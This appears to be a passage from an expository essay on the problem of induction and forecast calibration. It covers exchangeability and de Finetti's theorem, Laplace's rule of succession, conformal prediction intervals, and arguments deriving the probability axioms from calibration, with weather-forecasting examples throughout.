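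The last step makes her forecasts too cautious to be well calibrated. With the range of 61% to 99% that we calculated for the 80/20 forecaster, she would forecast 61% after seeing rain on 40 days out of 50. A better statistical method would give a narrower range and a forecast nearer to 80%. But as long as she always picks the end of the range nearer to 50%, the true frequency will usually be further from 50% than her forecast. Over many forecasts she will therefore be underconfident, though less so as her record grows.

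The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objected that such inferences rely on hidden starting beliefs. If a coin lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses, this procedure implies that the chance of heads is probably near 30%. Someone confident that the coin is fair should instead conclude that she saw an unusual run, although a fair coin gives 30 heads or fewer in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 tosses. Williamson replies that her grounds for thinking the coin fair are evidence too, and that the simple inference applies only when no such evidence exists. He says it is an open question how to combine the two kinds of evidence. That leaves many real forecasts without a rule, since forecasters nearly always know something besides the record.

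Williamson claims only modest progress on Hume's question. He notes that a sceptic could refuse to infer anything from a sample without proof that it was random. He thinks Campbell and Franklin's reply, if it succeeds, shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic. The reversing method suggests that the reply fails for someone who starts with no knowledge of the world.

### What the argument still assumes

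The argument needs very little else when the sample can be drawn at random. A hospital that wants to know how well its model did on last year's 50,000 patients can have a computer pick 300 at random at each forecast level and check only those. Every possible sample has the same chance of being picked, so the chance of drawing a misleading sample equals the share of samples that are misleading.

Nobody can include next year's patients in a sample today, but a sample taken in a fixed order might still be enough if chance had arranged the cases. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* illustrates this with a tube of 100 white balls. Someone draws a number from a hat and paints the ball in that position black. We then take the ball at the end of the tube. We should be 99% confident that it is white, because the black ball's position was chosen at random, even though ours wasn't. In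 the same way, a record of the earliest days could be a fair sample of all days if something like a shuffle had put the days in order.

The paper also proves that we may use direct inference whenever we have good reason to think that we are as likely to get any particular matching sample as any particular non-matching one. Each of the n possible samples then has probability 1/n, and if m of them match, the probability of a match is m/n.

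For the birds of a newly discovered planet, the paper's only support for this condition is the principle of indifference, by which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. But we can apply the principle in more than one way. Suppose a demon secretly ensures that our sample is misleading. If we have no evidence about demons either way, indifference seems to give this one a 50% chance of existing, and then the probability of a match is at most 50%. Even a 2% chance of a demon would rule out 99% confidence in the sample. Campbell and Franklin would dismiss the demon as a bare possibility. A less fanciful example is the person who gives every sequence of weather the same probability. She also applies the principle of indifference, and she learns nothing from 100 wet days.

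Höltgen accepts this limit, since he applies his result only where we have reason to think the record is an unbiased sample. For future events, that reason has to come from a judgment that past and future cases are alike in the relevant way. Exchangeability makes this judgment precise without requiring random sampling.

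## Exchangeability: treating past and future cases as interchangeable

Someone treats a series of cases as exchangeable if she thinks the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their joint probability. Suppose she is about to see three ravens, each black or white. She may think two black ravens and one white one a likely result or an unlikely one, but she has to give the same probability to black-black-white, black-white-black and white-black-black. In symbols, with outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ,

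P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n))

for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n. For yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of a sequence then depends only on how many of its members are "yes". An infinite sequence is exchangeable if this holds for its first n members, whatever n is. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced the condition in 1924, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti later built a theory of induction on it.

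This judgment supplies part of what Williams's argument lacked. Millican objected that a forecaster's record is the only sample containing no future cases, so it needn't behave like most samples. But if she treats the errors of all 1,000 forecasts she will ever make as exchangeable, in her view her first 500 are no more likely to mislead her than any other 500. So before she sees any results, her probability that her record will mislead her equals the share of all 500-forecast samples that are misleading.

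A weather forecaster wouldn't treat all days as exchangeable, since wet days tend to cluster. She might still treat the days when she forecasts an 80% chance of rain as exchangeable, at least roughly.

### Exchangeability and independence

Two outcomes are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Tosses of a coin with a known bias are independent, and they are also exchangeable, because multiplying the same chances in a different order gives the same product. But outcomes can be exchangeable without being independent.

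An example is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. It starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this. The probabilities of drawing two black balls and one white one are:

- black, black, white: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- black, white, black: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- white, black, black: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

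The order doesn't matter, yet each black ball makes the next draw more likely to be black.

Learning from a record requires this kind of dependence. If a person thought the colours of ravens were independent, with a chance she already knew, seeing 100 black ravens wouldn't change her expectation about the next one. Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias treats its tosses as dependent, even though people often call them independent, because a long run of heads makes her expect more heads.

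### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that if a person treats an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable, her probabilities are exactly those of someone who thinks the outcomes are independent with a fixed but unknown chance. Write θ for that chance. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, states the result as a formula for the probability of any particular sequence of n outcomes, r of which are "yes":

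P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dμ(θ).

The expression θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ is the probability of the sequence if the chance is θ. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by the mixture μ. Her probabilities determine μ uniquely.

Suppose the mixture has only two values. A listener thinks it rains on either 80% or 60% of the days that a forecaster marks 80%, and gives each possibility a weight of ½. Her probability for wet, wet, dry is ½ × 0.8² × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.136, and it is the same for the other two orders. Her initial forecast for the next such day is a 70% chance of rain. If it then rains on 40 out of 50 such days, that record is about 97 times as probable if the true figure is 80% as it is if the figure is 60%, so her forecast rises to 79.8%.

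De Finetti didn't believe in unknown chances, and his theorem lets people use the formula without assuming them. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) explains that μ can stand for a person's probabilities about how often the event would occur in an endless series. Someone who says "the coin has an unknown bias" can then be describing only her own expectations about what she will observe.

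The mixture also shows why two identical forecasts can change very differently in response to evidence. Porta Mana and colleagues mention a trickster's coin that always lands heads or always lands tails. Before the first toss, someone who doesn't know which should give heads a 50% chance, as she would for an ordinary penny. After seeing one toss, she should change her forecast to 100% or 0% for the trickster's coin but stay at about 50% for the penny. This is because μ puts half its weight at 0 and half at 1 for the trickster's coin, but nearly all its weight close to ½ for the penny.

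### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the case where μ is uniform, giving every chance between 0 and 1 the same weight. The answer follows from an argument about ranks.

Suppose we pick a number θ at random between 0 and 1. We then pick a number in the same way for each of n ravens, and call a raven black if its number is below θ. Given θ, each raven is independently black with probability θ, as the mixture requires. Since we picked all n + 1 numbers in the same way, θ is equally likely to take any position when we sort them by size. The number of black ravens is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, …, n, each with probability 1/(n + 1).

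There are n!/(r!(n − r)!) orders in which r of n ravens can be black, and by exchangeability they share that probability equally. So any particular sequence with r black ravens has probability

r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!.

The same sequence followed by one more black raven has r + 1 black ravens out of n + 1, so its probability is (r + 1)!(n − r)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing this by the first expression gives the probability that the next raven is black:

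(r + 1)/(n + 2).

After 100 black ravens out of 100, the probability that the next raven is black is 101/102, or about 99%. After rain on 40 of the 50 days with an 80% forecast, the probability of rain on the next such day is 41/52, or about 79%. Draws from Pólya's urn follow the same rule, because after n draws, r of them black, the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which r + 1 are black.

Confidence about the next case doesn't carry over to all later cases. Before she sees any ravens, her probability that the first N are all black is 1/(N + 1). After 100 black ravens, her probability that the next 100 are also black is therefore 101/201, just over half. Her probability that every raven in an endless series is black stays at zero however many black ravens she sees. To allow for a law that all ravens are black, she would have to put some of her mixture's weight exactly on θ = 1. If she put half of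 it there and spread the other half uniformly, 100 black ravens would raise her probability for the law from 1/2 to 101/102.

Other mixtures give other rules. Huttegger describes a family of them, which for yes-or-no outcomes have the form

(r + a)/(n + a + b),

where a and b are positive numbers. The rule works as if she had already seen a black ravens and b white ones. Laplace's rule has a = b = 1. Someone who spread her weight evenly over θ² instead of θ would have a = 2 and b = 1. She would start by giving the first raven a 2/3 chance of being black, where Laplace gives it 1/2, but after 100 black ravens she would say 102/103, which is almost the same as Laplace's answer.

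### Exchangeable beliefs that don't lead to learning

Exchangeability alone doesn't make a person expect more of what she has seen. The person from earlier sections who gives every sequence of wet and dry days the same probability has exchangeable beliefs, because reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability, yet she never learns from any record. Her mixture puts all its weight on θ = ½, so she reasons like someone certain that a coin is fair.

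When cases are exchangeable, seeing an outcome can make it less probable in the next case, although it usually makes it more probable. For example, an urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The orders black-white and white-black each have probability ½, so the draws are exchangeable. But drawing black first lowers the probability of black on the second draw from ½ to 0.

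De Finetti's theorem doesn't cover this urn because nobody can extend the series. A third draw would have to differ in colour from both of the others, by exchangeability, and there are only two colours. When a series can go on for ever, a "yes" can never make the next "yes" less likely. In that case,

P(second is yes | first is yes) = average of θ² / average of θ = average of θ + (variance of θ) / (average of θ),

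where the averages use the weights in μ. A variance is never negative. If it is zero, as for the person who is sure that θ is ½, she learns nothing. Otherwise the first "yes" makes her more confident of another.

Her forecasts will approach whatever frequency she observes only if her mixture also puts some weight on every interval of values of θ, however narrow. Even then, they may approach it slowly. If a and b are both 1,000,000, the mixture puts weight on every interval, yet after 100 black ravens she gives the next one a 50.0025% chance of being black.

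Real series are finite, and in 1980 Diaconis and Freedman showed how much difference this makes. Any exchangeable series of n yes-or-no outcomes is like drawing every ball, one at a time without replacement, from an urn of n balls, an uncertain number of which are black. Putting each ball back before the next draw would give independent outcomes with an unknown chance, as in de Finetti's theorem. For a few draws from a large urn, putting the balls back makes little difference, because the same ball would rarely be drawn twice. Diaconis and Freedman proved that some mixture of independent sequences always gives the probability of every event in the first k outcomes with an error of at most 2k/n.

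Suppose a listener treats 10,000 days as exchangeable and considers a record of 50 days and the day after it. Then k is 51, and the error is at most about 1 percentage point. For the urn with two balls, k and n are both 2, so the bound is 2, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound applies to the probabilities the listener assigns before she sees the record. If she thought the record very unlikely, her forecast for the next day can differ from the mixture's by more than the bound.

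### Sequences in which the last outcome matters

If a forecaster treats all days as exchangeable, her forecast depends only on how many of the days so far were wet. She will end up forecasting the base rate every day, which is calibrated if the base rate holds but isn't sharp. To do better, she has to treat some differences between days as relevant.

De Finetti therefore studied weaker symmetries, which he called partial exchangeability. In one version, only today's weather matters for tomorrow's. Take three six-day sequences, with W for wet and D for dry:

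- WWDWDD
- WDDWWD
- WWWDDD

All three sequences have three wet days, so someone with exchangeable beliefs gives them the same probability. The first two also begin with the same weather and have the same transitions between days: one wet to wet, two wet to dry, one dry to wet and one dry to dry. WWWDDD has different transitions. Someone with Markov exchangeable beliefs gives the same probability to sequences that have the same first day and the same transitions, so she can think WWWDDD more likely than the other two.

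Mathematicians call a process a Markov chain if the chance of the next outcome depends only on the present one. Diaconis and Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for this case. If a person's beliefs are Markov exchangeable and she is certain that the opening state will keep recurring, she reasons as if the days formed a Markov chain with unknown chances. Let α be the chance of rain after a wet day and β the chance after a dry one. If WW counts the times a wet day followed a wet day, and so on, the probability of a sequence, given its first day, is

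∫∫ α^WW (1 − α)^WD β^DW (1 − β)^DD dμ(α, β).

With a uniform mixture, Laplace's rule now applies separately to days after wet days and days after dry ones. Suppose 50 wet days were followed by 40 wet days and 10 dry ones, and 50 dry days were followed by 10 wet days and 40 dry ones. The forecast of rain tomorrow is 41/52, or 79%, if today is wet, and 11/52, or 21%, if it is dry. Someone who treated all the days as exchangeable would forecast about 50% in both cases. Knowing that the previous day's weather matters turns base-rate forecasts into forecasts nearly as sharp as the 80/20 forecaster's.

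Huttegger describes another version of exchangeability, for cases of different types, such as men and women in a medical trial. A doctor may treat men as exchangeable with other men, and women with other women, but not men with women. If her mixture links the two recovery rates, results for men will affect her forecasts for women. This effect shrinks as she collects results for women, because those results are direct evidence of the women's recovery rate.

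### Whether exchangeability answers Hume

Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, two of de Finetti's best-known followers, saw these results as a solution to Hume's problem that assumes nothing beyond the rules of probability. Skyrms and Diaconis defend the idea in their book *Ten Great Ideas about Chance*. Someone might think that the order of the ravens doesn't matter, that the series could go on for ever and that no frequency is ruled out. Even without a further premise that nature is uniform, she has to expect another black raven after seeing enough of them, or she will contradict her own earlier probabilities.

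On this view, it matters what a sceptic accepts. Skyrms's *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014) holds that there is little to say about complete scepticism but that more limited kinds are worth analysing. For example, de Finetti's theorem shows that a sceptic is inconsistent if she agrees that ravens are exchangeable and keeps an open mind about their colours, but denies that a very long record of ravens is any evidence about the next one.

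But the rules of probability don't require anyone to start with exchangeable beliefs. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, imagines someone who starts out confident, for no reason, that she will see 100 black ravens and then a white one. She obeys the axioms and updates by conditional probability, so once she has seen 100 black ravens, she is confident that the next will be white. Her beliefs aren't exchangeable, because she gives this order far more probability than the one in which the white raven comes first. Schwarz thinks a solution to the problem of induction has to explain why she is irrational. It should also explain what is wrong with someone who coherently concludes from all the evidence on climate change that greenhouse gases have nothing to do with it.

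Schwarz reports two replies from Skyrms. The first is that full exchangeability isn't necessary, because weaker symmetries such as Markov exchangeability are enough. The second is that anyone whose beliefs have some such symmetry will expect some past frequencies to continue, even if they are frequencies of Goodman's "grue" rather than green. Schwarz adds that these symmetries have a practical advantage. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible colour sequences for 1,000 ravens, far too many to track separately, but a person with exchangeable beliefs may need to remember only a few numbers. This may help explain why people expect the future to resemble the past. It doesn't show that they are right to, and it doesn't favour green over grue, because projecting grue takes no more memory.

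According to Huttegger, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held in his early work that if we know nothing about the order of the outcomes, rationality requires us to treat them as exchangeable. But ignorance doesn't determine which mixture to use. Giving equal probability to every possible number of black ravens leads to Laplace's rule, whereas giving equal probability to every sequence means we never learn from the ravens we observe. Smithson concludes in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that if indifference supports either side, it supports the sceptic.

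Huttegger explains that de Finetti treated exchangeability as a personal judgment about a situation, which requires knowing something about it, so ignorance is not enough. Someone who makes this judgment is justified in learning from frequencies, but only relative to that judgment. Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) likewise presents exchangeability as a definite initial state of mind, which a person then updates on statistical data.

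Howson accepts the mathematics but argues that the starting probabilities contain an added assumption, which on his reading of Hume every inference from past to future needs. There are so many possible infinite sequences that anyone must give nearly all of them a probability of zero, and doing so means deciding in advance which regularities the evidence can support. For example, 100 black ravens supported the law that all ravens are black only because we had already given that law half the weight in the mixture.

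John Norton's *Why Not Bayes* argues that every system of inductive reasoning restricts what can happen more than logic does, so it suits only those parts of the world where the facts match the restriction. His argument is about probability in general, but it also implies that exchangeability has to be justified by facts about the case at hand. For example, we have a reason to ignore the order of coin tosses if the coin doesn't wear down and people keep tossing it in the same way. Without such facts, Norton argues, probabilities can produce conclusions that no evidence supports. His example is Peter van Inwagen's argument about why anything exists. Only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if we spread our probability evenly over them all, the probability that nothing exists is zero.

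Exchangeability can be the wrong starting point for a sensible person. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz considers 20 coin flips that alternate heads, tails, heads, tails. Most people would expect heads next, because the flips seem to follow a pattern. If the same ten heads and ten tails had come in a jumbled order, they would give heads a 50% chance. Someone with exchangeable beliefs has to give both sequences the same probability and make the same forecast after each.

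As a repair, he suggests setting aside some probability for simple patterns and treating the flips as exchangeable only if none of those patterns holds. Very little probability is enough. Suppose someone gives one chance in a million to endless alternation starting with heads, and otherwise uses a uniform mixture. That mixture gives the alternating record a probability of 10! × 10!/21!, or about one in 3.9 million. After the 20 flips, she is therefore about 80% sure of the pattern and gives heads a 90% chance, compared with 50% after the jumbled record.

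The two sides agree on the theorems but disagree about whether a person has to justify the symmetry in her beliefs before she can rely on it. If she does, Hume's question is still open, because assuming exchangeability is one way of assuming that the next loaf will be like the earlier ones. Porta Mana and colleagues, who are sympathetic to de Finetti, complain that his approach leaves the reasons for the judgment outside the mathematics. If no justification is needed, the only answer to Hume's question is "given how you see these cases, this is what you should expect", and a person who sees them differently makes no mistake, a position Schwarz calls capitulation.

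The theorem is useful either way to someone deciding whether to trust a weather forecaster, because it narrows what she has to defend. She needs to claim only that the order of the days marked 80% carries no information, not that nature is uniform. She can partly check this, for example by seeing whether the wet days among them come in runs or whether the first half of the record differs from the second, but she can't check it for days that haven't happened yet.

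### Prediction intervals from ranks

So far exchangeability has described a person's beliefs. We can instead assume that the process producing the data is exchangeable, which gives guarantees that don't depend on anyone's mixture. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses this assumption to put a range around a forecast.

Suppose a weather service forecasts a high of 18°C for tomorrow. It looks up nine past forecasts from days that it didn't use to build its model. In order of size, they missed by 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.5 degrees. If these nine errors and tomorrow's are exchangeable and no two are equal, tomorrow's is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, just as θ was in the derivation of Laplace's rule. It will be larger than 2.7, the eighth-smallest past error, only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10.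 The service therefore announces a range of 18 ± 2.7, or 15.3 to 20.7 degrees, and this procedure has 80% coverage.

In general, using the kth smallest of n past errors gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it. For at least 95% coverage, k must be at least 0.95 × (n + 1). With nine errors, the service would need the tenth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the only range guaranteed to reach 95% includes every temperature. The service would need at least 19 past errors to give a narrower range with that guarantee.

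Coverage is a form of calibration. In effect, the service forecasts an 80% chance that the temperature will fall in its range, and the procedure makes that number right on average. This works even with a terrible model. If the model predicted 0°C every day, its past errors would be huge and the ranges very wide, but they would still have 80% coverage. Exchangeability is enough for the coverage, but narrow ranges also require a good model.

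### Why the coverage is an average

The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine errors that the service might have collected. If the nine it did collect happen to be unusually small, its ranges will be too narrow for as long as it uses them. When errors are independent and come from one continuous distribution, the long-run coverage of ranges based on nine errors typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 999 past errors, the typical difference is about 1.3 points.

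The 80% is also an average over different kinds of days. Suppose half the days are settled, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 degrees, and half are unsettled, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 5. With a very long record, the service will find that 80% of its errors are below 3 degrees. A range of ±3 covers every settled day but only 60% of the unsettled ones. If someone relies on the 80% to plan a boat trip on an unsettled day, the forecast will be off by more than 3 degrees more often than she expects.

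The service can fix this by keeping separate records for settled and unsettled days, much as the doctor treated men and women as separate groups. It would then announce ±1.6 on settled days and ±4 on unsettled ones, with 80% coverage on each. But it can't keep dividing the days indefinitely, because once the descriptions are fine enough, no past day matches tomorrow exactly. Unless the service makes assumptions about how errors vary between kinds of day, no method can guarantee 80% coverage for every exact description without making some ranges uselessly wide.

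### When the data aren't exchangeable

Suppose 90% of the days next season are unsettled, while the errors on each kind of day have the same distribution as before. Past and future days are then no longer exchangeable, and the coverage of the ±3 range falls to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for a change like this by weighting the past errors. Settled days now occur a fifth as often as before (10% instead of 50%), so each settled day in the record gets a weight of 0.2. Unsettled days occur 1.8 times as often, so each gets 1.8. The service then picks the range that contains 80% of the total weight, which is about ±3.9. This restores the full guarantee if the service knows the new mix of days and nothing else has changed. If errors on unsettled days have also grown, the weights won't correct for that.

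When nobody knows what has changed, a service can give more weight to recent errors. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 that the coverage then falls short of the target by at most a weighted average of how far each past case is from being interchangeable with the new one. This distance is the most that swapping the two cases could change the probability of any event. If no swap could change any probability by more than 5 percentage points, a range with a target of 80% still has at least 75% coverage. But the service usually can't measure this distance, because it depends on the day it is trying to forecast.

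An adaptive version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, adjusts the range after each outcome. The service starts *a*, the miss rate it currently aims for, at 20%. It lowers *a* by 4 percentage points after each miss, which widens the next range, and raises *a* by 1 point after each success, which narrows it. If *a* falls below zero, the range includes every temperature, so the service can't miss and *a* goes back up. If *a* reaches 100%, the range is empty, so the service must miss and *a* comes back down. So *a* always stays between −4% and 101%.

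This limits the number of misses. Over 1,000 days with m misses, a changes by (1,000 − m) − 4m = 1,000 − 5m percentage points. Since a started at 20%, it can't have fallen by more than 24 points or risen by more than 81. So m is between 184 and 204, and coverage is between 79.6% and 81.6%, whatever the weather.

The guarantee no longer needs exchangeability, but it is weaker because it covers only the success rate over the whole run of days, not the chance of success tomorrow. The service could meet the same target by announcing a range that covers every possible temperature on four days out of five and an empty range on the fifth. In practice, the ranges are useful only if recent errors are a reasonable guide to the next one.

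### Conformal and Bayesian prediction

Conformal prediction and de Finetti's theorem both start from exchangeability, but Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that the two are not, in general, equivalent.

The conformal range for an unsettled day was ±3 when half the days were unsettled and ±3.9 when 90% were, although an unsettled day was equally uncertain in both seasons. A Bayesian who knew how errors behave on unsettled days would ignore how common such days are. Datta and colleagues prove that standard conformal methods can depend on the mix of cases in this way, and warn that a range calculated for one setting may therefore fit badly in another.

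Conformal and Bayesian probabilities can also differ once the first nine errors are known. Before the service sees any of the ten errors, the tenth has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine. Suppose all nine are below 0.1 degrees. A Bayesian who knows that temperature forecasts are never that good will think the service has been lucky and give the tenth error much less than an 80% chance of being so small. The conformal guarantee still holds, because it averages over lucky and unlucky records, but it isn't a probability for this record. Datta and colleagues show that no single exchangeable probability assignment of the standard kind could give the conformal probabilities after every possible record. Anyone who used them as betting odds throughout could be offered bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

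They also prove that conformal and Bayesian predictions agree only in exceptional cases, but "exceptional" is a technical term here and doesn't measure how much the two differ in practice. With a long record and similar days, the two methods may give almost identical ranges.

Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths's 2025 paper *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* instead emphasises the connection, reinterpreting the conformal guarantee in Bayesian terms. Their method assigns a probability distribution to the shares of future errors that will fall between the observed ones. Averaging over this distribution gives the usual conformal answer. The full distribution also shows how far the coverage might be from its average, typically 12 points for a record of nine errors. A user can then choose a wider range that will probably have at least 80% coverage, instead of one that has 80% only on average.

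Datta and colleagues recommend a full probability model for forecasters who have to update their forecasts as news arrives or combine them with other information. They recommend then using conformal prediction as a final check on the announced ranges, as long as the cases used for the check are still exchangeable with the new ones.

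## What obeying the probability axioms does for calibration

A forecaster who works from a full probability model is coherent, but she may still be badly calibrated, like the person who gives a six a 90% chance on every roll of a fair die. Still, people can use the axioms to derive calibrated forecasts for some events from calibrated forecasts for others. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must also be completely confident that she will be calibrated in the long run, even if her forecasts are terrible.

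### Deriving the axioms from calibration

Suppose someone gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day a 40% chance on each of 100 days. Her 200 forecasts add up to 110, but exactly 100 of the events will occur, because every day is either wet or dry. So she can't be calibrated on both the rain forecasts and the dry ones. We know this before the first day, although we can't yet tell whether the rain number, the dry number or both are wrong.

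Höltgen applies similar reasoning to each of the axioms:

- If a forecaster gives some events negative numbers, those forecasts add up to less than zero. The number of those events that occur can't be less than zero, so she is miscalibrated on them.
- Suppose she is calibrated on some set of events and we add an event that is bound to happen. The number of events that occur goes up by 1, so she stays calibrated only if her forecast for the new event is 100%.
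- Suppose she is calibrated on a set that includes "this die will land on one" and "this die will land on two". Replace these with the single event "it will land on one or two". The number of events that occur stays the same, because the die can't do both. She therefore stays calibrated only if her new forecast is the sum of the two old ones.

The rule for conditional probability follows in the same way. Suppose a forecaster uses the same description of the situation on each of 100 days, and each day gives a 50% chance to a cloudy morning and a 40% chance to a cloudy morning followed by rain. If both forecasts are calibrated, 50 mornings will be cloudy and rain will follow 40 of them. To be calibrated on rain after a cloudy morning, she has to give it a 40/50, or 80%, chance on each of those 50 days. In general, if she is calibrated over n days, B occurs on n × p(B) of them and A and B both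 occur on n × p(A and B), so the calibrated forecast for A on the days when B occurs is p(A and B) / p(B).

Höltgen concludes that the probability calculus is a complete system for turning calibrated forecasts on certain sets into calibrated forecasts on related sets. He thinks this gives people a reason to obey the axioms, though not a conclusive one. He admits that the sets in his proofs are rather special, and compares them with the bets in Dutch book arguments. Those arguments show that a bookmaker could make a sure profit from anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms. In practice, a person who forecasts rain perfectly well but breaks the axioms when asked about a dry day will sometimes choose the wrong policy.

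### Van Fraassen's argument

In 1983 van Fraassen derived the axioms from calibration in a different way, starting from a single day's forecasts. He held that a judgment is unreasonable if we can tell in advance that events could never vindicate it, and he counted forecasts as vindicated if they are calibrated. A single 70% forecast of rain can't match a frequency, since it either rains that day or doesn't. So he imagined adding more days for which the forecaster would give exactly the same forecasts, and asked whether any possible weather could bring the frequencies as close to her forecasts as we like.

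The person who says 70% for rain and 40% for dry fails this test. However many days we add, the shares of wet and dry days add up to 100%, while her forecasts add up to 110%, so at least one forecast is off by 5 percentage points or more. Van Fraassen proved that a person passes the test on every finite set of events if and only if her forecasts for each day obey the axioms. If her forecasts obey them, we can fill the imaginary days with weather in the right proportions. If her forecasts break the addition rule by some amount, her errors on the events involved add up to at least that amount.

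He was answering a question that John Maynard Keynes had put to people who equate probabilities with frequencies: why should their probabilities obey the axioms if they may take them from different classes, as in the example of rain and snow in Toronto? Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of rain all day and a 30% chance of a day that stays dry. If we then ask her for the chance of one or the other, she doesn't have to look for a third class, because any answer except 50% would make it impossible for all three forecasts to be calibrated.

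The argument works only if we check calibration separately for each kind of event. Van Fraassen imagines someone who, on each of 100 days, gives a 30% chance to rain, 50% to "rain or snow" and 30% to "rain, snow or hail". It never rains, but it snows on 50 days and hails on 10 others. Of the 200 events she gave a 30% chance, 60 occurred, and of the 100 she gave a 50% chance, 50 occurred. She is perfectly calibrated at each level, yet she gives "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which violates the probability axioms.

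### Caie's objection

The philosopher Michael Caie objected that people who obey the axioms can also fail van Fraassen's test. Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains his main example, a sentence that is true exactly when a woman called Annie gives it a probability below 50%. If she gives it 30%, it is true, and so is every similar sentence to which she gives 30%, so the frequency is 100%. If she gives it 60%, the sentence and all those like it are false, so the frequency is 0%. Whatever probability she chooses, it differs from the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, even if she obeys the axioms. On van Fraassen's principle, she is irrational if she has any opinion about the sentence. Caie thinks this is wrong, because a person can't be obliged to do the impossible.

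Mahtani suggests asking only whether Annie's numbers could be calibrated if they weren't hers. Caie replied in a comment under her article that this is the best way to save the argument. But he doubts that we should care whether numbers could be calibrated unless Annie ought to aim for calibration. If she ought to, he thinks she should get as close to the frequencies as she can, and in some cases the closest numbers violate the axioms.

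The objection applies only to forecasts that influence the event, so a rain forecaster can ignore it. It could apply to a traffic forecaster if drivers stay at home whenever she announces a 50% or higher chance of a jam, and the roads jam whenever she announces a lower chance.

### Where the axioms stop helping

Derivations from the axioms preserve errors as well as calibration. If a forecaster's probabilities for rain and for snow are both 5 points too high on average, her probabilities for "rain or snow" will be 10 points too high on average.

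Addition also doesn't preserve calibration at each level. In the table below, a forecaster covers 400 days, and it never rains and snows on the same day.

| Forecast for rain | Forecast for snow | Days | Rainy days | Snowy days | Forecast for either (sum) | Days with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 60 |
| 20% | 40% | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 40 |
| 40% | 20% | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 40 |
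| 40% | 40% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 80% | 100 |

It rained on 40 of the 200 days to which the forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain, and on 80 of the 200 to which she gave 40%. The same is true of snow, so both sets of forecasts are calibrated at each level. Her summed probabilities for "rain or snow" are also calibrated over the full 400 days, since they add up to 240 and it rained or snowed on 240 days. However, it rained or snowed on 60% of the days with a summed probability of 40%, and on 40% of the days with a summed probability of 60%. She followed the axioms, but to forecast precipitation well she would also have needed to be calibrated on rain and on snow within each row of the table.

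Multiplying probabilities is riskier still. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two neighbouring towns a 50% chance of rain every day, and is calibrated on both. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of rain in both towns. But it will rain in both on 50% of days if they always get the same weather, and on 0% if rain in one always means a dry day in the other. The axioms allow any number from 0% to 50%. She can multiply only if she has a forecast for one town given rain in the other, which she multiplies by the other town's 50%. When the towns always get the same weather, that conditional forecast is 100%, so the chance of rain in both is 50%.

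A coherent forecaster can even be wrong every day. Suppose she gives rain a 99% chance on odd-numbered days and a 1% chance on even-numbered days, and thinks the days are independent. If it rains on every even-numbered day and no others, she will keep making the same forecasts forever without violating the probability axioms.

In 1985, Teddy Seidenfeld questioned whether calibration is a good standard for judging forecasters. He argued that over a short run it tempts them to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster is sure that exactly five of the next ten days will be wet. She thinks five of the days have an 80% chance of rain and the other five have a 20% chance. If she announces these numbers, she will be calibrated at each level only if exactly four of the five likelier days are wet. If she says 50% every day, she is certain to be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts hide which days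 she thinks are likelier to be wet. The Brier score avoids this problem because it rewards honest forecasts.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid's theorem of 1982 concerns a forecaster who makes a forecast, learns the outcome, updates by conditional probability and then makes the next forecast. We may test her on any days that we pick before seeing their weather. Let πₖ be her average forecast on the chosen days up to day k, and let fₖ be the share of those days on which it rained. According to her own probabilities, if the test set never ends, it is certain (in the sense of having probability one) that

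fₖ − πₖ → 0.

The feedback is essential. The trickster's coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. A person who has to forecast 100 tosses before seeing any should give heads a 50% chance each time. She is coherent, yet she knows she will be miscalibrated, because either all the tosses will be heads or none will. If she sees each toss before forecasting the next, she gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss and then forecasts the other 99 correctly.

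The theorem depends on her error on each chosen day, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Her forecast is the average outcome she expects given everything she knows that morning, so she expects an error of zero on average, however the earlier days turned out. Her errors are therefore like winnings from a series of fair bets, and mathematicians call their running total a martingale.

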